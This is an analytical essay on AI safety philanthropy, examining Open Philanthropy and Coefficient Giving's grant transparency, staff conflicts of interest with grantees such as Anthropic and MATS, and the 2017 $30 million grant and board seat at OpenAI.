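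Open Philanthropy had also expected to publish thorough reviews of how its grants turned out. In *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, Davis (2018) explained that it had dropped this plan because of hits-based giving. Many long shots fail even when no one makes a mistake, so staff had learned little from following each grant closely. Instead, they would have informal calls with grantees and write publicly about results mainly when these were especially informative. For renewals, investigators would score their earlier predictions and revisit their original questions without repeating the whole investigation.

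This directly supports the critics' claim that hits-based giving weakens feedback, since the funder itself gave the policy as its reason for checking less. One of Davis's examples also suggests that failed grants can be worth studying. Open Philanthropy had paid for a programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, which placed 58 people in 2016 against a target of 150. Staff decided not to renew the grant after learning that American farms were less interested, and visas harder to arrange, than they had expected. Only a follow-up after the grant had apparently failed revealed that two of the farms obtained 59 more visas once the funding ended. Open Philanthropy might therefore have stopped too soon, or the first grant might already have paid for the hardest part.

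Public explanations of grants became much shorter. In February 2024, Grilo looked at Open Philanthropy's largest grant in each of 30 focus areas (*Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*). These grants averaged $14.2 million, but 23 of the 30 had only one paragraph of explanation. Other funders' write-ups were generally no longer. Longview's were about the same length, and SFF's were usually a few words. In mid-2025, Open Philanthropy stopped producing even summary pages for most grants. Coefficient Giving now promises only database entries, usually within a few months (*Our Process for Publishing Grants*).

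Lewis Bollard, who leads the funder's farm animal welfare grants, has defended short write-ups. He argued that staff need time to write longer ones and agree the wording with grantees, and that grantees share less confidential information if they expect it to appear online. Open Philanthropy used to publish some applications, and the meat industry used one from the Guardian to argue that the newspaper's reporting on factory farming was biased. Bollard also doubted that many people would read longer explanations or could act on them. This is a reasonable case against publishing everything, but it applies less to AI safety, where a growing number of new donors could use the analysis to decide what to fund.

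A commenter on Grilo's post who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses called them "pretty good". This is useful evidence against the charge that grants are thinly investigated, but it comes from one person who saw an unknown selection. The commenter feared that if Open Philanthropy published its analyses, readers would find ordinary errors and treat them as proof of incompetence. Another commenter replied that GiveWell publishes its calculations, gets plenty of criticism, and earns more trust as a result. GiveWell has also dropped programmes after new evidence showed that its original case was too optimistic.

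Small grants need a different standard. The LTFF made about 200 grants a year, and its parent organisation had two full-time employees. One of these employees said that managers had written fairly detailed reasons for their grants when a round contained only 27, but that doing this for every grant would now take hundreds of pages a year.

The case for longer explanations is stronger for Coefficient's largest grants. If a grantmaker directs $30 million in grants in an 1,800-hour year, spending ten hours explaining one grant could delay about $167,000 of others. That delay matters, but the amount is less than 1% of a $20 million grant, and a colleague could do much of the writing.

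## Do personal ties decide who gets funded?

An entry in a grants database doesn't show whether a group won a grant on its merits or because a grantmaker already knew and trusted its staff. To show that favouritism does harm, critics have to establish that funders and grantees know each other, that these ties change which grants get made, and that the changed decisions are worse.

Critics and funders disagree about how personal ties affect grant decisions, but not about whether the ties exist. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff are active in, or have close personal ties to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. The field is so small that a grantmaker who knew nobody in it would probably know little about the work.

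### When reviewers know the applicant's work

The best evidence comes from American medical research funding. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li, who also co-wrote the study of NIH scores, studied how reviewers judge work close to their own. She counted a reviewer as linked to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's research.

Li compared NIH applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different mixes of permanent and temporary panel members. Permanent members tend to have more influence. The applicants' work was of similar quality, so if those cited by more permanent members won more grants, influence was the likely reason. Comparing cited applicants with all others would not have separated influence from quality, because researchers whom reviewers cite are probably better on average.

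To judge rejected applications as well as funded ones, she counted citations to papers that each applicant published within a year of the panel's meeting and that closely matched the proposal. Funded applications averaged about 10 citations and rejected ones about 9, so the panels had turned down plenty of good work.

Li found that reviewers were both more biased and better informed about work in their own area. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, citing an early draft, reports that each additional permanent member linked to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3%. But linked reviewers were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around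 3%.

This supports the critics' claim that ties change decisions, but also Karnofsky's view that they don't make the decisions worse. A linked reviewer may help a mediocre applicant whose topic she likes, but may also recognise an outstanding proposal that a neutral reviewer would miss. In Li's data, the gains from expertise matched or slightly exceeded the losses from bias.

Her result doesn't transfer easily to AI safety. A reviewer can cite someone's papers for years without meeting them, whereas some AI safety grantmakers have lived with, worked with or dated people in the field. Friendship can add bias without adding much expertise. An NIH panel also has many members who can outvote a biased colleague, while one or two people may decide a Coefficient grant. Citations are also a problematic measure of quality here. Reviewers and applicants in the same circle tend to cite each other,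 so reviewers may predict citations very well even when the circle is pursuing a bad idea.

Li herself worried, she told the American Economic Association, that students from minorities or rural institutions might see a field as "clubby" and decide not to enter it. She told Love that researchers who expect bias may also put less effort into their applications. A comparison of applications misses both effects, because some of the people affected never apply.

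### Who the grantmakers are

Green-Lowe thinks shared backgrounds bias AI safety funders towards research. For his 2025 survey of grantmakers' careers, he read the public profiles of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF, looking for experience in political advocacy. He counted people as experts if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including at least one job that involved persuading others to adopt a political position.

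He found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, for a total of five. By a similar method he counted 19 researchers, or almost four for every advocate. He had separately estimated that American AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate. He suspected that grantmakers were funding the kind of work they understood and enjoyed.

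The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on five borderline cases, which included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. Green-Lowe counted each as half advocate and half researcher. Researchers would still outnumber advocates by about 2.2 to one if all five were advocates, and by 8.6 to one if all five were researchers. He also classed recent graduates as researchers, worked only from public profiles, and left out SFF's anonymous recommenders.

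Establishing causation is harder. A funder with good reasons to favour research would both hire researchers and fund research, so the two ratios would match even without bias. The survey also measured careers rather than friendships. A former academic may favour a stranger's research proposal because it feels familiar, which is a kind of favouritism but doesn't involve a personal tie.

Green-Lowe's point about outside advice is closer to the charge that personal ties decide funding. He accepted that funders consult people with political experience, but said many of these advisers were quite junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who had recently moved to Washington. He feared that grantmakers gave too much weight to advisers who were also friends. He based this on private conversations, so readers can't check how common it is.

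Recent hiring offers a partial test of whether grantmakers' backgrounds drive their choices. Open Philanthropy hired an experienced governance specialist in April 2025, shortly after it turned down Green-Lowe's group, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. If backgrounds do drive choices, both funders should have begun funding more advocacy than they otherwise would have, but nobody has published a comparison that shows whether they did.

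### What funders disclose

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand a grant. It explained that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily.

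Privacy is a good reason to withhold the details of a romantic relationship, but a weaker reason to omit that a conflict of interest existed. Removing these disclosures left the people who approve grants as well informed as before, but outsiders lost their main evidence of how often personal ties and grants coincided.

Coefficient Giving's current rules still require grantmakers to disclose ties internally. Each grantmaker keeps a list of family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and others whose interests overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list and recommends what to do. It may tell the other approvers about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the grantmaker off the investigation. Coefficient also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and may treat a failure to disclose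 as a performance issue.

These rules are sensible, but they leave a lot to judgement. The remedy depends partly on whether Coefficient can find a suitable alternative reviewer, which will often be hard in a specialised field. The public summary doesn't specify which ties require a grantmaker to step aside, or how often anyone has done so. An "independent" reviewer may also be one of the grantmaker's colleagues.

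The LTFF made nearly the opposite choice about openness. In a draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, its managers decided that few conflicts should stop a grant or exclude a manager completely, and aimed to compensate by being very open about conflicts when they recommended a grant. One manager later said that, in practice, managers would definitely step aside over a romantic relationship, very probably over an employer or housemate, and probably over a close friend, but would normally only disclose other ties.

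Green-Lowe objected that this lets two researchers who know each other through work recommend funding for each other. Li studied such people, and her results suggest that excluding them might do more harm than good. SFF is stricter when a recommender declares a conflict, and does not let that recommender fund the applicant.

Funders could disclose more about conflicts of interest without exposing anyone's private life. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *COI policies for grantmakers* suggests sorting conflicts into levels, such as "moderate" for housemates and coworkers and "high" for close family and current partners, and letting grantmakers declare a conflict without explaining it. Coefficient could publish the level beside each grant and say whether the conflicted person took part in the decision.

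### Karnofsky, Anthropic and its evaluators

The tie between Coefficient and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, attracts the most suspicion. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will manage the risks of more powerful models.

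Karnofsky had given up control of grants well before then. According to *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024), he helped run Open Philanthropy through July 2023 and left its staff in April 2024 to join a think tank. He explained that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and that his marriage made it important to avoid confusion about this. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board of directors for a time. By May 2025 Open Philanthropy no longer listed him on either of its boards, but it is unclear from the public record whether he was still a director when he started at Anthropic.

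Karnofsky may have kept his influence after his authority ended, since he helped build the organisation and shaped its thinking on AI. A former leader can influence a funder through old colleagues without discussing a grant. When Karnofsky left, Moskovitz wrote that the previous fourteen years of his and Tuna's giving would have looked very different without him. Moskovitz also thanked Daniela Amodei for persuading Karnofsky to come to San Francisco, where the couple first met him.

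This matters because Coefficient supports people who examine Anthropic's products. METR does such work by measuring how long and difficult a task AI models can complete, and its results include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger called METR a good home for work that some of his long-serving AI strategists used to do, and said he was glad that Coefficient could support such work in some cases. A funder that wanted to protect Anthropic could fund timid evaluators or hint that criticism was unwelcome, but no public evidence shows that Coefficient has done either.

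Before Karnofsky changed jobs, some people already took seriously the possibility that personal ties influence funding. Habryka recalled that the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy did fund the center in 2022.

Some reports in 2026 put Coefficient's giving to organisations that evaluate Anthropic at $336 million. This appears to be a mistake. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists roughly the same figure for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding since 2014. That total would include training programmes, university research and policy work, so Anthropic's evaluators can have received only part of it. The site is not authoritative, and its total appears to omit Coefficient's much larger giving in 2025, but it suggests where the figure came from.

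The prospect of a future job may create a stronger incentive than old friendships. Berger wrote that some of the people Coefficient tries to recruit are also considering safety work at large AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. A grantmaker who might later want such a job has a reason not to offend Anthropic, even without knowing anyone there. Coefficient requires staff to disclose former employers, but companies where they hope to work are much harder to list.

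Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, offered some evidence against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy is soft on AI companies. Around the start of 2025 he clarified in a post what his team did and didn't fund, then posted examples of staff and grantees publicly criticising leading AI companies. A colleague had gathered the examples for convenience, and two of the people listed turned out to be journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples show that some grantees felt free to criticise the companies, but not how many others kept quiet.

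### Berger's wife and MATS

Berger's wife joined MATS, one of Coefficient Giving's best-known grantees, as a research manager in December 2025, after a decade as a data scientist at Uber. He disclosed this in a footnote to his letter for Coefficient, which praises MATS.

The marriage can't explain why Open Philanthropy first funded MATS, because that grant came six years earlier. But the marriage could affect future renewals, and it gives Berger a personal reason to think well of the programme. He didn't say in the letter whether he would stay out of decisions about MATS. Even if he stays out, the staff who investigate MATS work for an organisation he runs, so an internal reviewer would not be fully independent. That is a good reason to use an outside reviewer, and MATS is a large enough grantee to justify the cost.

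The timing also shows that funding can create ties. When one funder pays for much of a field, its staff, former staff and their families will often find the most interesting jobs nearby at its grantees. A count of ties in 2026 would include many that formed after the grants, so it would overstate how often friendship led to funding.

### Grants to strangers and losses among friends

Coefficient has also funded people it barely knew. Its call for technical proposals was open to anyone and helped it more than triple its technical giving in 2025. Tsimerman won approval for his institute within two weeks of first speaking to Coefficient. The investigator behind the Helena grant said he had no conflict of interest.

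These examples refute the claim that only friends get money, but they don't show that strangers have an equal chance. Even in an open call, a familiar name or a respected referee may help an applicant. Coefficient has since closed its open call for AI governance, the area where Green-Lowe complained of a closed circle.

Habryka's complaint is almost the opposite of Green-Lowe's. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, and belongs to the rationalist community, a group interested in clear reasoning and AI risk that has long overlapped with Open Philanthropy's staff. In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, including work by many organisations associated with that community, which suggests that friendship with grantmakers doesn't guarantee funding.

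*Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises a podcast in which Habryka argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Habryka said that it was no longer enough for a good project to have a low risk of embarrassment, because the low risk also had to be obvious. He also said that Open Philanthropy's staff didn't talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. The podcast mostly gives one side, since Habryka had lost support himself and Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of joining the recording.

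Muehlhauser accepted part of this. Good Ventures had told his team that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, although he said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than critics believed. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He thought promising right-of-centre projects were scarcer than funding, since millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for them. Habryka replied that Muehlhauser's team rarely met the people who could do this work, partly because of choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. If Habryka is right, personal ties may limit which opportunities grantmakers see, even when they judge every application fairly.

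The two also disagreed about how much other donors could make up for Good Ventures. Habryka guessed that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was untrue. By 2025 other donors provided roughly a fifth of the money that Coefficient directed across all its causes, which still left Moskovitz and Tuna with most of the influence. That share is far more than the 5% implied by Habryka's guess, although he wanted to count only donations that would not have happened without Open Philanthropy.

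Habryka's complaint weakens the charge that grantmakers favour their friends, but it hardly defends the system. In his account, decisions depend on the personal concerns of one donor, whom most applicants will never meet. Coefficient estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, because they include work that Good Ventures is poorly placed to fund. This is the nearest thing to evidence that the donor's identity makes the grants worse, though the estimate comes from an organisation that wants outside donors to give more.

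### Donors from Anthropic

Anthropic's staff may soon become some of the field's largest donors. The company's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, their pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion, more than five times what Coefficient had given to every cause by that September. Other employees have pledged shares too. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had filed to go public, which should make it easier for them to sell shares and donate the proceeds. The pledges are not legally binding, and not all of the money will go to AI safety.

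This money could reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for political campaigns and faces tight limits on funding lobbying groups. Individual donors have more freedom and could support rationalist organisations, right-of-centre groups or lobbying groups such as Green-Lowe's. Hundreds of donors would also disagree about what to fund, so an applicant rejected by one could try many others.

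But most of these donors would share a financial interest in Anthropic. If an evaluator's report delays a Claude model or persuades a government to restrict it, a donor who still owns Anthropic shares may lose money. One critic of the company feared that its staff would mostly fund technical research that AI companies find comfortable, rather than campaigners who want to stop the development of superintelligent AI. This could happen even if the donors act in good faith, because people who chose to work at Anthropic presumably believe more than most that its approach to safety is a good one.

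The conflict would also be unusually concentrated in Karnofsky's household. His wife's pledge alone would be worth about $5.4 billion at the February valuation, so the couple could become one of the field's largest funders while he works on Anthropic's safety policy. In 2024 he wrote that he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president, whether or not she kept her shares. He also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his, though a pause would probably lower the value of those shares. A financial interest doesn't determine what someone believes, but grantees may still hesitate to do anything that would test its influence on him.

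Donors could lower the risk by selling their shares before they fund anyone who evaluates the company. They could also promise an evaluator several years of funding in advance, through an organisation they don't control.

### How a funder could test the charge

Coefficient already has much of the data needed to test whether ties change its decisions, including application records and the relevant relationships its staff list every year. It could compare approval rates for applicants with and without a prior tie and publish only the totals. This would not identify anyone if the groups were large enough.

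Approval rates alone could mislead in either direction. Suppose Coefficient funds 50% of applicants whom its staff already know and 20% of strangers. The gap might reflect favouritism, or the known applicants might be better, since grantmakers tend to get to know people who do good work. Equal rates wouldn't prove fairness either. Most grants begin when a grantmaker approaches someone, and a stranger who never gets that first conversation doesn't appear among the rejections. The figures should therefore include how each applicant came to the funder's attention.

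Li's method suggests a better comparison. When several grantmakers could handle an application, Coefficient could assign it to one of them at random and see whether similar applicants do better with a grantmaker they know. A few years later, reviewers who didn't know about the ties could rate the results, including what rejected applicants went on to do. The most informative cases are the applications that barely won funding. If, among these, grants to people the grantmaker knew turn out worse than grants to strangers, the funder has probably been holding them to a lower standard; if they turn out better, it may have been too hard on them.

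A test like this would take a few hundred applications and some time. It would work for ordinary results, such as whether a team finished its research and whether other specialists found it useful. It would be much less informative about hits, because one brilliant project found through a friend could be worth more than all the mediocre ones found the same way.

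## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab just over a year old. Critics can make all four charges against this grant. Open Philanthropy never published its full reasons, its leader lived with two of OpenAI's researchers, and no review of the results appears to be public. Informed people have since called it both the funder's best grant and a serious mistake.

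### What the money was for

OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. The funder received no shares. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

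Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to the few organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI and had the researchers to do it, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. Such organisations could give safety researchers a good place to work and make their subject respectable. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a relationship that would be useful in many possible futures over a bet on one line of research.

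Much of this has held up. Open Philanthropy chose the laboratory that went on to release ChatGPT from a list of two, and anyone who calls the grant careless has to account for that. But predicting that OpenAI would be important does not show that a board seat would change what it did.

The published case was weaker on that second point, because it gave no reason to think that one director could change OpenAI's course if the others disagreed. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI, yet it expected general support to be "likely beneficial on its own" and did not discuss whether the money might speed up the development of dangerous systems.

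Open Philanthropy knew that the size of the grant would surprise people. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy commented briefly on the size but thought it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking". That excuse is weaker for this grant than for any of its others in the field, because this one was the largest.

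### Two housemates and a fiancée

Open Philanthropy did disclose its personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties matter because Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates "in large part" on the opinions of its technical advisers. It consulted its advisers again while investigating the grant, but did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among those it asked. It also counted "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage, because they would help the organisations communicate.

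Both men probably knew OpenAI far better than a neutral reviewer would have, but they also worked for the applicant. Open Philanthropy reported talking to other laboratories and safety organisations, which helps. It didn't say who had approved the grant or whether Karnofsky had recused himself. It also didn't say whether colleagues without such ties had checked the grant, as his own safeguards called for. Karnofsky was the executive director, so any colleague who checked his judgement would have been reviewing their own boss.

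### The promised reviews

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. It listed these questions for following up the grant:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups, judged by its talent and its chances of building transformative AI?
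- How closely did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main issues of AI risk?

Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

These are good questions, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any answers. It had promised only to carry out the reviews, so it may have answered the questions privately. Outsiders can easily answer the second, since OpenAI remained a leader. The first matters most and is the hardest for outsiders to judge.

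Open Philanthropy handled a smaller AI grant very differently. In 2015 it gave $1,186,000 towards a call for research proposals by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Weeks after announcing the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) published a follow-up on the 2015 grant, examining what its involvement had achieved, which projects it was responsible for funding and what it had learned. The OpenAI grant was 25 times as large, but by the time it ended, Open Philanthropy had dropped its plan to review grants thoroughly in public, for the reasons Davis gave in 2018.

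### What became of the board seat

Within eight months of the grant, some of OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit company. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, quoted a 6 November 2017 entry from co-founder Greg Brockman's private diary: "we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* disputes Musk's account with notes from that day. How much Karnofsky knew about these discussions is not public. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could raise money from investors.

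The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* list Karnofsky as a director from 2017 to 2021. He reportedly left because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. Open Philanthropy thus lost its place on the board because of the same relationship that had connected him to OpenAI in 2017.

Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. Some observers guessed that Karnofsky had recommended her, but Open Philanthropy seems to have had no formal right to choose his successor.

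In November 2023 the board removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Toner later testified in Musk's lawsuit that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, she was used to the board "not being ... informed about things". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote.

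Musk lost the case in May 2026, when the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That verdict doesn't settle how well Altman kept the board informed. Toner and Sutskever had both left the board by the end of 2024.

OpenAI completed a larger restructuring in October 2025. Besides its stake in the company, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a special class of share that lets it control the company's board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the foundation would keep this control even if it sold its whole stake. But the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that the nonprofit shared all but one of its directors with the company. Although a nonprofit still has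 legal control, as it did in 2017, few of the people exercising it are independent of the business.

### How much influence did it buy?

Critics think the failed removal of Altman shows that the board seat was worth little. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't keep him from returning. One critic added that the relationship made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people worried about AI risk to work there.

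A defender replied that the outcome could easily have been different. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, prediction markets indicated that he might well stay out, and if he had, few people would now call the grant's effect on governance disappointing. This is a fair reason not to judge a bet only by its result. That weekend, one observer saw a substantial chance that the board's decision would prove a major blunder and some chance that it would be one of the best ever made.

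But the defence covers only the final vote. If OpenAI's managers routinely kept the board uninformed, as Toner testified, the directors lacked influence long before they tried to use their strongest power. Her ChatGPT example comes from the year after Karnofsky left the board, so it doesn't show what he achieved in his four years there.

Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, answered questions about those years on a forum. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He also said that it was hard to prove what any one director had changed, and that he wasn't sure what people could legally share. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the grant had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them.

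Neither answer identifies a decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was on its board. Board members have to keep some confidences, so the lack of examples isn't strong evidence that he failed, but it leaves outsiders unable to answer Open Philanthropy's first question.

Some defenders credited the grant with OpenAI's July 2023 promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. One commenter thought this alone suggested that the grant had been worthwhile. Another pointed out that the promise covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, while the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew that fast, a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027 (0.2 ÷ 4.2⁴). Karnofsky had also left OpenAI's board two years before the promise, and nobody has shown that he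 had anything to do with it.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also argued that people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in the lab's early decisions. He did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

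The distinction is sound, and it answers critics who argue simply that the grant was bad because OpenAI turned out badly. If OpenAI was going to be dangerous anyway, a seat on its board was more valuable. But the distinction also means that OpenAI's good conduct can't count in the grant's favour unless Karnofsky helped bring it about. His ties to OpenAI and Anthropic also gave him personal reasons to judge OpenAI both kindly and harshly.

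### Hoffman's argument about the price

When the grant was new, some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a board seat at a bargain. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in funding, so $30 million looked like 3% of its eventual funding. Hoffman disagreed. He argued that if OpenAI didn't need the cash, it must have wanted something else in return for the seat, and he thought the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support. A respected funder of AI safety would be vouching for a laboratory whose main work was making AI more powerful.

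One reader replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed the endorsement. Another said she had never met anyone who took OpenAI's safety work more seriously because of Open Philanthropy. Hoffman worried less about people who already followed the subject than about newcomers a year later, who would see OpenAI on a list of AI safety grants and assume that the experts approved.

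Readers also suggested innocent explanations, such as that OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice and charged for the board seat only to discourage other groups from asking for one. Hoffman thought there was probably some truth in this, but he noticed that many of the charitable explanations, including some he had heard privately, required Open Philanthropy to have misled the public about its reasons. He preferred to judge the reasons it had given. When a funder explains only part of its thinking, its supporters have to guess at the rest, and their guesses may contradict what it said.

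The most useful objection was that OpenAI's $1 billion was pledged rather than in hand, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what it could spend. Hoffman answered that this would change his argument but not his conclusion. If the money was trivial to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had instead contributed its reputation, and if it was substantial, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk.

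### What share of OpenAI's money was it?

Later records show that the money was substantial. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was about $135 million, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 22% of it, not 3%. The tax filings that ProPublica collected suggest a slightly larger share for the years of the grant:

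| Year | Contributions to OpenAI | $10 million as a share | OpenAI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $33.2m | 30% | $28.7m |
| 2018 | $49.9m | 20% | $51.5m |
| 2019 | $33.6m | 30% | $3.3m |
| All three | $116.7m | 26% | $83.5m |

The shares are calculated as if OpenAI received the money in equal yearly payments. The nonprofit's reported spending fell in 2019 because most of the work moved to the new for-profit arm, whose costs are not included in the nonprofit's filing.

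Moskovitz argued that the grant made little difference to OpenAI's progress. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at "effectively 0%", which must be right, since the laboratory had already been running for over a year. After reviewing messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier, or that the first donors might have given more.

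The accounts fit his first scenario fairly well. OpenAI ended 2018 with net assets of $2.2 million. If it had received $20 million less by then and spent the same, its liabilities would have exceeded its assets by about $18 million. At its 2018 rate of spending, $20 million covered less than five months, so without that money OpenAI would probably have had to find investors or cut back some months earlier.

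Moskovitz's second scenario, that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the rest of its founders' $1 billion promise, looks less likely. Donors never gave most of that money, and Musk, the most prominent of them, left the board in February 2018.

A commenter thought that even a few months' funding could have been decisive, because frontier research is partly luck. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being an impressive model. In this example, the $105 million from other donors would have given OpenAI a 65% chance of drawing at least one impressive model (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵), and the $30 million grant would have raised that to 74%. That increase of nine percentage points is large if an impressive model is what brings in billions of dollars.

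Moskovitz, who had sat on another AI laboratory's board while it raised money, called this a bad analogy. In his experience, investors had paid for a good story and small signs of progress. To survive, OpenAI would have needed only enough promise to raise another $30 million, not a breakthrough worth $1 billion. His argument seems the stronger one, given how well known OpenAI's researchers were. He hoped that taking part had slowed AI down and doubted that it had sped AI up. Without the grant, OpenAI might also have created a for-profit arm and brought in large investors sooner, in which case the grant delayed the race slightly.

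### What would a small speed-up have to be worth?

People who disagree about the grant often disagree about how to trade speed against safety. One defender said that making the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade, though he thought the real speed-up was much larger. The person he was debating guessed that a 0.1% speed-up might do more harm than the extra focus on alignment would do good, but was unsure enough that a decent counterargument could change their mind. Over ten years, 0.001% is about 50 minutes and 0.1% is less than four days.

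A rough calculation shows what the seat had to achieve. If losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point to the chance of an AI catastrophe, it adds 10,000 micro-dooms, or about 27 for each day lost. If Open Philanthropy could have spent the $30 million on other projects at $54,000 per micro-doom, the price at which NunoSempere would fund enthusiastically, those projects would have averted about 560 micro-dooms. To break even, the seat therefore had to avert about 560 micro-dooms, plus 27 for each day of speed-up. The last column of the table assumes that OpenAI accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the total risk.

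| Speed-up of the whole field | Cut in total risk needed | As a share of OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 percentage points | 2% |
| One week | 0.07 percentage points | 3% |
| One month | 0.14 percentage points | 6% |
| Five months | 0.47 percentage points | 19% |

Five months is far too high an estimate for the effect of the money alone, because it assumes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the field would have made progress during that time without the $20 million. If OpenAI could have replaced nine-tenths of the money, the grant moved it forward by about two weeks. If each month gained at OpenAI moved the whole field forward by a tenth of a month, the field gained a day or two. On these assumptions, the board seat justified the grant if it made OpenAI a little more than 2% safer. That is a modest requirement, but a director who can't persuade the rest of the board might not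 meet it.

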